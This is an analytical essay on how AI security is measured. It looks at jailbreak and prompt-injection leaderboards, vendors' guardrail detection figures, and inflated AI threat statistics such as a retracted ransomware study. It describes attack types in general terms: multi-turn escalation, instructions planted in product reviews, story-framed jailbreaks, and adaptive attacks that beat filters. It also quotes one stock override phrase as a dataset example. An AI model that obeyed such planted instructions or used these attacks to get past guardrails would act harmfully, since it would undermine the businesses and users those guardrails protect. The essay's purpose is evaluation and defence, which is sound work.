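The solution is *w* = 31.31 / 48.10, or about 65 percent. The table shows the figures in Cisco's May 2026 report under different weights, converted to resistance as on the leaderboard.

| Weight on multi-turn attacks | GPT-5.4 | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.3 | 66.0 |
| 50% (Cisco's choice) | 86.3 | 79.0 |
| 65% | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| 80% | 79.7 | 86.9 |
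| 100% | 75.3 | 92.1 |

At Cisco's equal weights, GPT-5.4 would be "Excellent" and Nova 2 Lite "Good". With 80 percent of the weight on multi-turn results, the labels would be reversed. The weight at which the two models tie is uncertain because the attacks came in clusters. It would be about 79 percent if GPT-5.4's true multi-turn rate were 16 percent, and about 55 percent if that rate were 33 percent, the two ends of the wider range worked out earlier. Equal weights favour GPT-5.4 throughout that range.

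It is harder to say whether equal weights are right. Cisco writes that multi-turn conversations are "where attackers actually live", which suggests that multi-turn results should get well over half the weight, and that would put Nova 2 Lite first. But a planted product review has only one chance to fool a chatbot, so single-turn resistance matters to a shop whose chatbot reads reviews.

Equal weighting can also hide opposite weaknesses. Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed 18.10 percent of single-turn attacks and 73.35 percent of multi-turn ones, while Amazon's Nova Lite failed 63.61 and 28.87 percent. Their combined scores would be nearly tied at 54.3 and 53.8, though Gemini 3 Pro is weak mainly in multi-turn conversations and Nova Lite mainly against single messages.

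Lakera's index has the same problem. In one of its examples, a model scored 84.0 for direct attempts to get round its instructions and 78.7 for hidden instructions that make it add something to its answers. A second model scored 67.0 and 100.0. Lower scores are better, so the second model is the better choice for a shop whose chatbot reads only its users' messages, and the first is better for a shop whose chatbot also reads reviews. If the shops chose by average score, both would pick the same model.

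### Scores that move when models do not

CASI scores change from month to month, and F5 often treats the changes as changes in the models. In its June 2026 notes, F5 Labs wrote that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family had the steepest decline of any family. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B fell from 91.03 in May to 73.31. But anyone can download the Qwen3.5 models, and a downloaded model stays the same, although its behaviour might change slightly if a company hosting it adds a filter or compresses it to save money. F5 Labs (2026) also changed the test that month by adding an attack called Topic Bridge, which invents a conversation that drifts from whatever the model is reading to what the attacker wants.

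All seven models that appeared in both the May and June top tens lost points. The gap between the score and 100 roughly tripled for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (from 9 points to 27), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano (from 9 to 25) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from 3 to 9). A harder test is a more likely explanation than three companies weakening their models by about the same proportion in the same month, particularly since one of them could not alter the copies people had already downloaded.

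In August the scores went back up. The table shows the four models that stayed in the top ten from May to August.

| Model | May 2026 | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (downloadable) | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |

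GPT-5.4 Nano's rise of 15.6 points between July and August may not reflect a repair by OpenAI, because two downloadable models in the table also rose that month, the Qwen model by 12 points and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra by 11. Changes were larger lower down the ranking. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Zai, rose from 46.58 in July (F5 Labs, *Adversarial Tales*, 2026) to 74.65 in August (F5 Labs, 2026), and xAI's Grok 4.3 rose from 16.25 to 70.28. F5 Labs did not explain these rises in its August report. It contrasted the new Grok 4.5, at 45.20, with Grok 4.3, at 70.28, without mentioning that Grok 4.3 had scored 16.25 a month earlier.

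In its notes for August 2025, F5 acknowledged that average CASI scores fell by 12.5 percent because AI agents had written the whole pack of 10,000 attack prompts for the first time. F5's *The authority trap* (2026) stresses that scores can also change because providers alter a model's instructions or filters without changing its name. This is plausible for models that companies only rent out. F5 Labs' *The Small Model Cliff* (2026) reports that scores for Claude models with a fixed release date changed by less than 2.5 points between February and May 2026, while the score for the original GPT-5 changed by 29.9 points and the score for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro by 55.7.

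The Claude models' steady scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that scores 98 has little room to move while the attacks are easy for it. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by only 1.62 points in those months, then lost 4.69 in June alone. *The authority trap* gives Qwen3.5-4B, another downloadable model, a CASI score of 80 in one passage and 58 in another. F5 could separate the two causes by running the old and new attacks on the same models in the month of the change. Statisticians do much the same when they change the basket of goods behind a price index.

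ARS has the reverse problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored exactly 87.34 in all twelve monthly tables from July 2025 to June 2026. Agents that improvise their attacks would be very unlikely to produce the same score to two decimal places every month, so F5 probably reused the old one. Doing so would save money, but it would put scores from 2025 attacks beside scores from newer ones, in tables that F5 (2026) described in a press release as "monthly-updated".

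### Errors and gaps in the record

F5 keeps its old tables online, which makes these checks possible, but it seems to have pasted April's CASI results over those for February 2026. The two tables match in every row, including the cost column. The February table lists GPT-5.4 at 94.36 and Grok 4.20 at 89.61. Both scores are higher than the 85.82 that took tenth place in March, yet neither model is in March's top ten. *The Small Model Cliff* also gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a February score of 98.06, which would have put it second, but the February table omits it.

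A "top ten" can also leave out models that scored well enough to be in it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.43 in April, above the listed leader's 98.30, but is not on the list. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 95 in May but were missing from the June list, where the tenth-place model scored 64.33. Either both lost more than 30 points in a month or F5 stopped listing them as newer versions arrived. A company still using GPT-5.4 could not tell from the tables which had happened.

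Two later lists are undated. In the newer version of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Claude Sonnet 5 leads with 98.00 and GPT-5.4 is back, in fourth place with 93.21. In a snapshot on F5 Labs' *threat research* page, where the latest article dates from 23 November 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 is first with 94.90 and Claude Sonnet 5 is not in the top five. In April 2025, when CalypsoAI ran the index, it asked readers to record the version number whenever they cited a score.

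The performance figures have also changed. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 53.4 percent in July, 41.7 in August and 23.2 in the undated list. One possible reason is that F5 entered the model at different reasoning levels, which could also change its security score.

### Why vendors change and hide their tests

Vendors have good reasons to keep replacing their attacks. In July 2025 CalypsoAI reported that Crescendo, a well-known attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, was succeeding less and less often, while its own unpublished attacks, FRAME and Trolley, still worked well. CalypsoAI concluded that developers were "teaching to the test", blocking named attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. An index based on a fixed, public list of attacks would have shown this as an improvement. Hofer and colleagues add that once newer models resist nearly every attack in a test, their scores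 cluster near zero and the test can no longer distinguish them.

The same argument supports keeping the prompts secret, at least while they are in use, but not the category weights, since a developer who knew how much a category counted would still not know which prompts were in it. Snyk publishes its formula and keeps changing its attacks. A vendor could also release prompts after retiring them, so that outsiders could check past scores.

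Hofer and colleagues also criticise rival benchmarks, writing that popular rankings of AI agents measure ability but not security, and that academic security tests cover narrow tasks. Their strongest example is b3, a benchmark from Lakera and Check Point that judges only an agent's next action, so it would miss a harmful action three steps later. This criticism of b3 is fair, but Hofer and colleagues do not discuss CASI, RiskRubric or Cisco's leaderboard. They also say that comprehensive third-party testing is lacking, though FAR.AI, which sells no protection, had announced its own ranking in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

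Snyk's defence of its scores is weaker. Hofer and colleagues argue that the scores may understate the risk but that the order of the models still holds, provided every model faced the same attacker and tasks. That would follow if a stronger attacker raised every model's ASR by a similar amount, but in F5's data, new attacks lowered some models' scores much more than others'. GPT-5.4 Mini lost 4 points between May and June while GPT-5.4 Nano lost 17, which reversed their order.

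### Security scores and general ability

A security score can also measure a model's general ability. In Conley and Chang's summary, *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared many safety benchmarks with models' general ability and the computing power used to train them. Scores for truthfulness and resistance to fixed attacks rose closely with general ability, so a better score could mean only that the model was more capable. The link was weak for tests of bias and tests with adaptive attackers.

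Models of similar ability can get very different CASI scores. In June 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview had an average performance of 57.2 percent and a CASI score of 19.14, while Claude Opus 4.8 had 61.4 percent and 91.62. A lack of ability can also raise a security score. In its notes for September 2025, CalypsoAI explained that GPT-5 Nano scored higher than the full GPT-5, 86.44 against 82.34, because smaller models often fail to follow a complicated jailbreak, so the attack fails as well. Phi-4, which was in the ARS top ten in June 2026 with an average performance of 10.4 percent, may have benefited from this. A buyer would rather have a model that understands the attack and refuses, because a model that is only confused may become easier to attack as it improves.

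F5 has reversed its view of reasoning. In October 2025 F5 credited reasoning in its notes with "meaningful security benefits", because Grok 4 Fast scored 80.69 with reasoning and 70.65 without. In June 2026 F5 Labs wrote that reasoning versions reliably score worse, citing Grok 4.20, which scored 9.18 with reasoning and 51.95 without. Cisco had just found the opposite for Grok 4.1 Fast. Both findings may be right for the attacks used, since the models differ and Topic Bridge works especially well against models that reason. F5 Labs also described a high "cost of safety" as the sign of a model working hard to stay within its limits, and noted that it goes with low CASI scores. That is bound to happen, because the cost is the price divided by the score. The figures for both versions of Grok 4.20 imply the same price, 8 dollars, so the whole difference in "cost" comes from the scores.

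### When an index can settle a choice

An index provides the best evidence when both models faced the same attacks in the same month and their order stays the same when the attacks change. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4 to 16 points above Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in every month from May to August 2026, which is decent evidence that Haiku resists this kind of attack better. The index doesn't show whether the Qwen model or GPT-5.4 Mini is more resistant, because Qwen led in May and August and Mini led in June and July.

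A ranking is also more credible when separate tests agree on it. In June 2025, CASI and Lakera's index both ranked Claude Sonnet 4 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4o below both. The two indexes used different attacks, so their agreement carries some weight. Tests agree less about other models. Lakera ranked Llama 4 Maverick last of 14, almost 32 points worse than GPT-4o, while ARS ranked GPT-4o above Maverick in June and below it in July.

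F5 also looks to outside research for support for its index, CASI. *Adversarial Tales* reports that a jailbreak hidden in cyberpunk stories worked on 35 percent of attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94 percent against Alibaba's Qwen3 Max. F5 Labs took the fact that this order matched its own ranking as evidence that CASI "measures something real". A month later it described a study of an attack that gives the model a twisted moral rule and asks it to reason from that rule. The attack worked on 89.2 percent of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4 and 86.7 percent against GPT-5, although Claude Sonnet 4 had been well ahead of GPT-5 in CASI. F5 Labs drew no conclusion about its index from the second study.

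The score must also come from testing the exact version and settings the buyer will use. Under Cisco's equal weights, Grok 4.1 Fast would score 39 ("Poor") with reasoning off and 66 ("Fair") with it on.

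## How vendors measure their own guardrails

A guardrail can fail by letting an attack through or by blocking an honest customer. An attack success rate covers only the first kind of failure, so vendors use other measures for their guardrails, all calculated from four counts.

### Five measures from one table

Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot receives a million messages, and 1 in 10,000 is an attack. The shop's guardrail catches 98 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 2 percent of the ordinary messages.

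| | Attacks | Ordinary messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 98 | 19,998 | 20,096 |
| Let through | 2 | 979,902 | 979,904 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The detection rate, also known as recall, is the share of attacks that the filter flags, here 98 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary messages that it flags, here 2 percent. Precision is the share of alarms that are real: 98 out of 20,096, or about 1 in 205. Accuracy is the share of all messages that the filter sorts correctly, which is 98 percent. F1 combines precision and the detection rate:

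F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

For this filter it comes to about 1 percent.

The vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 98 percent accuracy for a filter whose alarms are almost all false. A filter that never flagged anything would be even more accurate, at 99.99 percent. Precision is low because there are 9,999 ordinary messages for every attack, so the 2 percent that are wrongly flagged far outnumber the attacks. In a test with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 ordinary messages, the same filter's accuracy, precision and F1 would all be 98 percent. Unlike accuracy, precision and F1, the detection rate and the false-positive rate do not depend on the share of attacks.

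Nobody knows whether 1 in 10,000 is the right attack rate for a given company, but false alarms outnumber real ones well before attacks become that rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that scored 0.879 on a common scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. When 2 percent of the agent's runs contained an attack, the detector raised 12.2 false alarms for every real one. At 0.1 percent, only about 1 alarm in 250 would be real.

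Check Point reports that Lakera's guardrail has a 98 percent detection rate and a 0.5 percent false positive rate. At those rates, if 1 message in 10,000 were an attack, about 1 alarm in 52 would be real. That may be acceptable if each alarm only goes into a log for staff to review, but it is harder to accept if each alarm ends a customer's conversation.

### What "95 to 98 percent accurate" can mean

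Vendors routinely claim 95 to 98 percent accuracy or more, according to Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap*. Mindgard sells testing, so it could profit from its advice to hire independent testers. It reports that several customers found a large gap between a vendor's claims and real performance, but gives no figures. It also uses "accuracy" and "detection rate" interchangeably. If a vendor's "98 percent accuracy" is really a detection rate, it doesn't measure false alarms.

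Mindgard's account of where the numbers come from has more support. It writes that vendors often test on public collections full of obvious attacks, such as "Disregard previous instructions", which any competent filter should catch. HiddenLayer sells a detector and so has the opposite interest, but its *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* similarly warns that vendors train on known attacks until old test sets give inflated detection rates. Many attacks in one collection of 602,000 come from a contest in which players tried to make a model write "I have been PWNED", so a filter that does well on them may only be good at spotting that phrase.

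Vendors can write their own test messages instead, but these may resemble the training data. The Brazilian company Quickium was unusually open about this. *GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the three networks in the company's filter had an F1 of 87 percent on 50 messages the company had generated with a language model, but only 67 percent on 200 messages from a public set the network had not seen. Half of the public messages are harmless, so a filter that flagged every message would also have scored 67 percent.

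Overlap between training and test data can raise a score much further. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Zhuowen Liu (2026) of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology tested 15 detectors on several public benchmarks, setting each detector's false-positive rate at 1 percent. PIGuard, a free detector that an earlier comparison had recommended, caught 95.1 percent of the attacks in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. It caught 2.1 percent on AgentDojo, which simulates an assistant that handles email, banking and travel. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs.

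Some vendors disclose such overlaps. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its guardrail caught 99.9 percent of the attacks in a Russian-language test set, and that at least 27.1 percent of that set overlaps with the guardrail's training data. Other vendors may be unable to tell whether their test and training data overlap. *Gate AI* (2026) says that the language models underlying its own product and every competitor's almost certainly learned from text that included well-known test sets.

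The vendor also chooses the detector's cut-off. Most detectors score each message from 0 to 1 and flag everything above the cut-off, which is often 0.5. Lowering it catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. At its default cut-off, PIGuard flagged 29.5 percent of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, enough to interrupt 59.8 percent of the tasks. It gave a score of 1.00 to a message that read "Password updated." When the cut-off was raised so that PIGuard flagged only 1 percent of harmless outputs, its detection rate fell to the 2.1 percent given above. A vendor can make almost any detector look good by reporting detection at one cut-off and false positives at another.

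Many vendors leave out the false-positive rate. *Gate AI* collected published results for competing products and found that it was the measure they reported least often. Even a published rate depends on which harmless messages the vendor used. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that scored an F1 above 98 percent on test messages like those in its training data, but it wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless messages about security. They had chosen that set to provoke false alarms, so the furniture shop should expect far fewer, but a company whose customers often write about passwords and break-ins might not.

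### GuardionAI ranks its own product first

GuardionAI sells a guardrail called ModernGuard and publishes what it calls "independent benchmarks" for procurement and vendor selection. The ranking on its *Runtime Guardrail & LLM Security Benchmark* page shows only F1 scores. ModernGuard leads with 86.33 percent, followed by the filters from Microsoft Azure (42.98), Google (18.72) and AWS (10.83).

GuardionAI's *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages* gives more detail, including the false-positive rates. The last two columns below apply its figures to 100,000 messages, of which 10 are attacks.

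| Guardrail | F1 | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attacks caught, of 10 | Ordinary messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGuard | 86.3% | 84.6% | 16.3% | 8.5 | About 16,300 |
| Azure | 43.0% | 27.9% | 2.4% | 2.8 | About 2,400 |
| Google | 18.7% | 10.7% | 4.7% | 1.1 | About 4,700 |
| AWS | 10.8% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.6 | About 300 |

ModernGuard catches far more attacks than the others, but it also blocks about one in six ordinary messages, and few businesses could use it at that setting. The F1 score obscures this because it ignores the ordinary messages that a filter lets through, and because attacks made up most of the test. GuardionAI doesn't publish the test messages or how many there were, but the precision, detection and false-positive figures imply that about 59 percent were attacks. On that test, a filter that flagged every message would have an F1 of about 74 percent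 and rank second.

GuardionAI also tested each of the four products at only one setting, medium to medium-high sensitivity. The Azure and AWS filters might catch many more attacks if they too were allowed to block 16 percent of ordinary messages, and ModernGuard might catch far fewer if it were held to 2.4 percent. A fair test would first set every filter to the same false-positive rate, as Liu did.

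The ranking also lists products from Lakera, Protect AI, Meta and Alibaba in fifth to eighth place with blank scores, although GuardionAI reports testing only the top four products. In another ranking, based on attacks in finance and online retail, GuardionAI gave Lakera's guardrail an F1 of 86.0 percent and its own 97.2 percent. Lakera's score there matches ModernGuard's in the main ranking, but the two tests used different messages.

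In January 2026 GuardionAI released a new version with an F1 of 96.3 percent. The table in its *ModernGuard-1* documentation repeats the older leaderboard results but labels the precision and recall figures as scores for English and for other languages. The leaderboard shows AWS's filter missing 94.3 percent of attacks and the documentation shows 5.1 percent, but both give it an F1 of 10.8 percent. A filter that missed only 5.1 percent would have an F1 of about 97 percent on the leaderboard's mix of messages. Buyers have little reason to rely on the error rates in either table until GuardionAI corrects one of them.

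### Several vendors, each in first place

Other vendors also come first in their own comparisons. NeuralTrust reports detecting 92 percent of jailbreaks with 2.3 percent false positives. Alice's *AI Security Benchmark Report* (2025) gives Alice's detector the highest F1 score of six detectors, 85.7 percent, on more than 28,000 messages. According to *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the vendor Guardrails AI lists its own products first in most categories of its index.

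The table compares three of these vendors' results for the AWS and Azure filters with those of Wavestone, a consultancy. Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* used a public set of messages, a third of them malicious.

| Publisher | Measure | Its own product | AWS | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI | F1 | 86.3% | 10.8% | 43.0% |
| Lakera | PINT score | 98.1% | 92.8% | 84.3% |
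| NeuralTrust | Detection at matched false-positive rates | 92% | 18 points behind | 59 points behind |
| Wavestone | F1 | None | Above 80% | Above 80% |

AWS scores higher than Azure in Lakera's and NeuralTrust's tests but lower in GuardionAI's. Wavestone recommended the AWS filter to companies that most want to block attacks, but GuardionAI found that it caught about 1 in 18 of them. Differences in the test messages probably explain some of the gap. GuardionAI's attacks include conversations that turn hostile gradually, and Wavestone's public set may contain attacks that the cloud companies had already trained on.

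A vendor's test can favor its own product without any dishonesty. The vendor builds its filter and its test from the same idea of what attacks look like, and it knows how to configure its own product better than a rival's. It is also unlikely to publish a test in which its product ranks poorly.

Lakera's benchmark, the Prompt Injection Test (PINT), addresses some of these problems. Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* conceded in 2024 that developers had tuned their filters to public tests so heavily that the scores meant little, and that a filter could score 99 percent on one without being effective. PINT contains 3,007 English messages, including attacks, ordinary chats, public documents and harmless messages that look like attacks. Lakera (2024) publishes the categories, the scoring program and the date of each test. It withholds the messages so that nobody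 can train on them, but researchers can ask for access. Lakera promises never to train its own guardrail directly on them.

That promise doesn't remove Lakera's advantage. Some of the attacks come from Lakera's own database, and a filter trained on other entries in that database would have been trained on similar attacks. Neves and colleagues cite research showing that testing on new messages from the same sources as the training data can inflate a detector's score by up to 8.4 points, compared with testing on a source absent from the training data.

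Lakera tested Azure's filter in April 2024, its own in June 2024 and AWS's in February 2025, so the ranking compares versions from different dates. The single score also combines missed attacks with false alarms. It is probably a weighted average, because 98.0964 percent of 3,007 messages is not a whole number, which rules out plain accuracy. A buyer with an engineer can look up the weights in the public scoring program, but not the false-positive rate behind each score.

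### Tests in 2026 by people with no filter to sell

Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail vendor, and the UK government's AI Security Institute helped fund the work. At its default setting, Lakera's guardrail caught 95.6 percent of prompt injection attacks, close to the advertised 98 percent, but it also flagged 14.4 percent of harmless messages, where Check Point had advertised less than 0.5 percent. On jailbreaks, it caught 95.3 percent of attacks and flagged 81.9 percent of harmless messages.

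For the last figure, Waibl and colleagues counted a question with harmless content as harmless even when it was written as a jailbreak, such as an elaborate role-play. Lakera could reply that a filter should be suspicious of that form, and that a furniture shop loses little by blocking it. We can therefore infer little from this figure about the shop's ordinary traffic, but the 14.4 percent is harder to dismiss.

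Guardrails did much better at recognising plainly harmful requests. The best specialised filter, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9 percent of them and flagged none of 300 harmless requests. A claim of 95 percent detection can therefore be true for an easier task. General-purpose models asked to judge the same messages did about as well, but the specialised filters were around five times faster.

Independent tests also give conflicting results. PIGuard caught 92.1 percent of prompt injections with 0.3 percent false positives in the test by Waibl and colleagues, but it caught 2.1 percent in Liu's AgentDojo test. Protect AI's free detector scored 91.6 percent on PINT and had an F1 of 90.4 percent in Shire and Kim's main test, but in Liu's AgentDojo test it caught 0.5 percent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

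Liu's explanation is that a detector works on text that resembles its training data. Waibl and colleagues took their prompt injections from two public sets of messages typed to a chatbot, while Liu used the records and confirmations that an agent reads from its tools. Horizon-Labs' detector did best on this tool text, catching 82.2 percent of AgentDojo's attacks and every attack in a second agent test, with almost no false alarms. Its developers had trained it on similar text, and Liu found no overlap between the training data and the test sets. But it caught only 37.7 percent of the attacks in BIPIA.

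A shop should therefore look for a test on messages like its own. It can measure the false-positive rate itself, because nearly all of its real messages are ordinary. If the filter flags none of 1,000 typical messages, the true rate is probably below 0.3 percent. In Liu's tests, a detector that raised many false alarms in one agent test usually did so in the other, while detection rates varied widely between the two.

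### Attackers who adapt

All the detection rates above come from attacks chosen in advance or generated for a test, whereas an adaptive attacker adjusts the attack to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attacks defeated most of twelve published defences, although the original tests had mostly put attack success near zero. A score on a fixed list therefore shows how well a filter stops people who send messages like those on the list. It is at best an upper limit on the detection rate against more determined attackers, as Liu notes about the 2026 tests.

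Filters can still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues write that filters block some unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. Mindgard's testers have got past every guardrail they have encountered, but the company still calls guardrails a valuable layer of defence.

How much a filter helps depends on who is attacking. Suppose a shop faces 100 attacks a year, 95 of them copied from the internet and five from people who adapt their attacks. Its filter stops 98 percent of the copied attacks and 10 percent of the others. About six attacks get through, a reduction of 94 percent. But if each adaptive attack does 100 times as much damage as a copied one, the filter reduces total damage by only 24 percent, even though the vendor's 98 percent figure is still correct.

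## How threat statistics are produced

To judge how much a guardrail would help, a company needs to know how many attacks to expect, and it usually relies on published threat statistics for this. Most of these come from security companies, which count incidents using customers' records, their own investigations or the websites where criminals list their victims. These companies also survey security staff about what has happened to them and what they fear.

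AI attacks are especially hard to count from either source, because victims usually can't tell whether the attacker used AI. A fraudulent email written by a language model looks much like one written by a careful person. Whoever compiles the statistics has to decide which incidents count as AI attacks, and that decision can affect the results more than the data does.

### How 2,811 incidents became "80 percent"

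*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, states that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" in 2023 and 2024 (2,272 of 2,811 recorded incidents, or 80.83 percent). Two researchers from MIT's Sloan School of Management wrote the paper with two employees of Safe Security, which sells software for estimating cyber risk.

The paper includes no dataset and doesn't define an AI-driven attack, but its tables show how Siegel and colleagues counted such attacks. They listed criminal groups they believed used AI, then counted every attack by eight of those groups as AI-driven. If a gang had once used a chatbot to edit a ransom note, all its attacks would count. The table gives the figures for 2024 and the reference Siegel and colleagues cited for each group.

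| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI | Reference given |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Play | 340 | No | None |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | No | None |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes | US government advisory |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes | US government advisory |
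| Cactus | 93 | Yes | A security vendor's post on stopping the group |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | A security vendor's page on one attack |
| Funksec | 74 | Yes | Check Point study of a group "powered by AI" |
| Total | 2,811 | 2,272 | |

Gooding (2025), writing about the paper for the security company Socket, reports that none of the government advisories mentions AI. The four groups with advisories account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks counted as using AI. If those groups were not classed as AI users, the AI share would fall from 81 to 20 percent. If only Funksec were classed that way, it would be under 3 percent. The decision about LockBit alone moves the share by 29 points, so the figure depends much more on ten judgements about groups than on the 2,811 observations.

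The total of 2,811 incidents is exactly the sum of the ten groups' attacks in 2024, so it leaves out attacks by all other gangs. If other gangs carried out another 2,000 attacks that year, the eight groups' share would be 47 percent. Siegel and colleagues describe the 2,811 incidents as covering 2024 in one place and 2023 to 2024 in another, but their table lists a further 2,751 attacks for 2023. The same eight groups carried out 82.2 percent of the attacks listed for 2023, slightly more than in 2024. The method therefore doesn't support the paper's claim of a surge in AI-driven ransomware, and it couldn't detect one because a group's label never changes.

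A smaller figure in the paper went through a similar change. Siegel and colleagues write that AI-generated phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) have risen by over 1,000 percent since 2022. They cite a press release from the security company SlashNext, whose title gives a 1,265 percent increase in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT. That figure covers all phishing emails, so it does not show how many of them ChatGPT or any other model wrote.

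### From working paper to headline, and back

The paper's table listed attacks by groups that supposedly used AI, but publicity and later articles presented the result as a finding about the attacks themselves. In September 2025 MIT Sloan publicised the paper in a post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, repeated the claim in a headline that credited MIT alone, though the article also named Safe Security. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

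Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks many of these groups, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said it described almost every major ransomware group as using AI without evidence. Siegel and colleagues wrote that REvil, a ransomware gang, used AI to set its ransom demands. Beaumont replied that the gang predated the boom in generative AI and that none of the cited sources contained the claim. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, objected that the paper seemed to count any group known to use AI for anything, without explaining how that use was known. He added that several of the groups had died out before 2023. That last criticism applies only to the paper's examples of AI-powered ransomware, because all eight groups in its count have attacks recorded in 2024.

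Gooding also compared the claim with two broader reports from 2025. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found criminals using AI for phishing emails, cloned voices and searches through stolen data, but knew of AI-driven malware only from researchers' demonstrations. In Verizon's annual study of data breaches, stolen passwords and unpatched software were the main ways attackers got in. A company that believed the 80 percent figure might have bought AI defences with money it needed for better login security.

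The title page names the two Safe Security employees and their jobs, so readers could see that the company had helped write the paper. The paper has no statement on funding or conflicts of interest. Safe Security's undated *Technical Advisory Board* page lists Michael Siegel, the paper's first author and director of the MIT programme behind it. The news site Techzine reported that two MIT professors sat on the company's board and that the company was funding the collaboration. Siegel's listed role is advisory, a weaker tie than a directorship, but a reader would still want to know about it. The company also advertises that it developed its product's algorithms with MIT, and the paper cites one of its promotional articles. The MIT programme, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, is a consortium whose members pay to take part, as Gooding explains. The evidence that the figure is wrong comes from the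 paper's tables, not from these ties, but the ties explain why having MIT's name on the figure was valuable.

MIT Sloan took the paper down in autumn 2025 and posted a notice that the paper was being updated after "some recent reviews". TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes Siegel's reply that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. The second point is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a subtitle that begins "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". The rewritten post, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, has a note that MIT removed the post's references to the paper. No revised version of the paper seems to have appeared.

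Not everyone who read the claim saw the corrections. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* notes that one TechRadar writer covered both the original finding and its collapse, but did not mention or link to the first article in the second.

In January 2026 Siegel's programme and two partners won a €700,000 grant for a project that will use large collections of malware to distinguish AI-driven threats from conventional ones, according to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (2026). Siegel and his MIT co-author, Sander Zeijlemaker, spoke at the project's launch. The working paper needed that kind of measurement before it could give a percentage.

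### One answer in a thousand

Surveys of losses can go badly wrong even when everyone answers in good faith, as Florêncio and Herley showed in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), although asking the victims seems to avoid the labelling problem. One person can add any amount to the total in such a survey, whereas each person in an election poll adds only one vote.

Suppose a vendor asks 1,000 companies what AI attacks cost them last year. Of these, 960 lost nothing, 39 lost $10,000 each, and one lost $50,000 but mistakenly reports $5 million. If the vendor scales the average up to a country with 200,000 companies, that one error raises the national estimate from $88 million to about $1.08 billion.

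| | Correct answer | With the typing error |
|---|---|---|
| Total reported | $440,000 | $5,390,000 |
| Share from one company | 11% | 93% |
| Average per company | $440 | $5,390 |
| Median loss among the 40 victims | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| National estimate | $88 million | $1.08 billion |

Understated losses could not offset this overstatement. Even if all 39 other victims wrongly answered zero, the total would fall by only $390,000. Because losses can't go below zero but have no upper limit, errors tend to raise the average. The overstated answer doesn't change the median, the middle value.

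A few implausible answers can greatly inflate a survey's estimate of losses. When the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed about 5,000 people on identity theft in 2006, it discarded two such answers. Florêncio and Herley calculate that keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, tripling it. The risk is greater when a survey finds few victims, because each victim's answer then has more effect on the total. In another survey, of 4,000 people, about three people reported identity theft through phishing.

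Surveys that only ask whether an incident happened are less affected by outliers, but loose definitions can still distort their results. Suppose 2 percent of 1,000 companies really had an AI security incident, and 3 percent of the rest answer "yes" because a chatbot once gave a customer the wrong delivery date. The measured rate would be 4.9 percent, and most of the reported incidents would be false. Victims may also be more likely to reply. If half of the victims and a tenth of the other companies answered, the measured rate would be about 9 percent instead of 2 percent, even with perfect definitions. Surveying more companies in the same way would not fix either problem.

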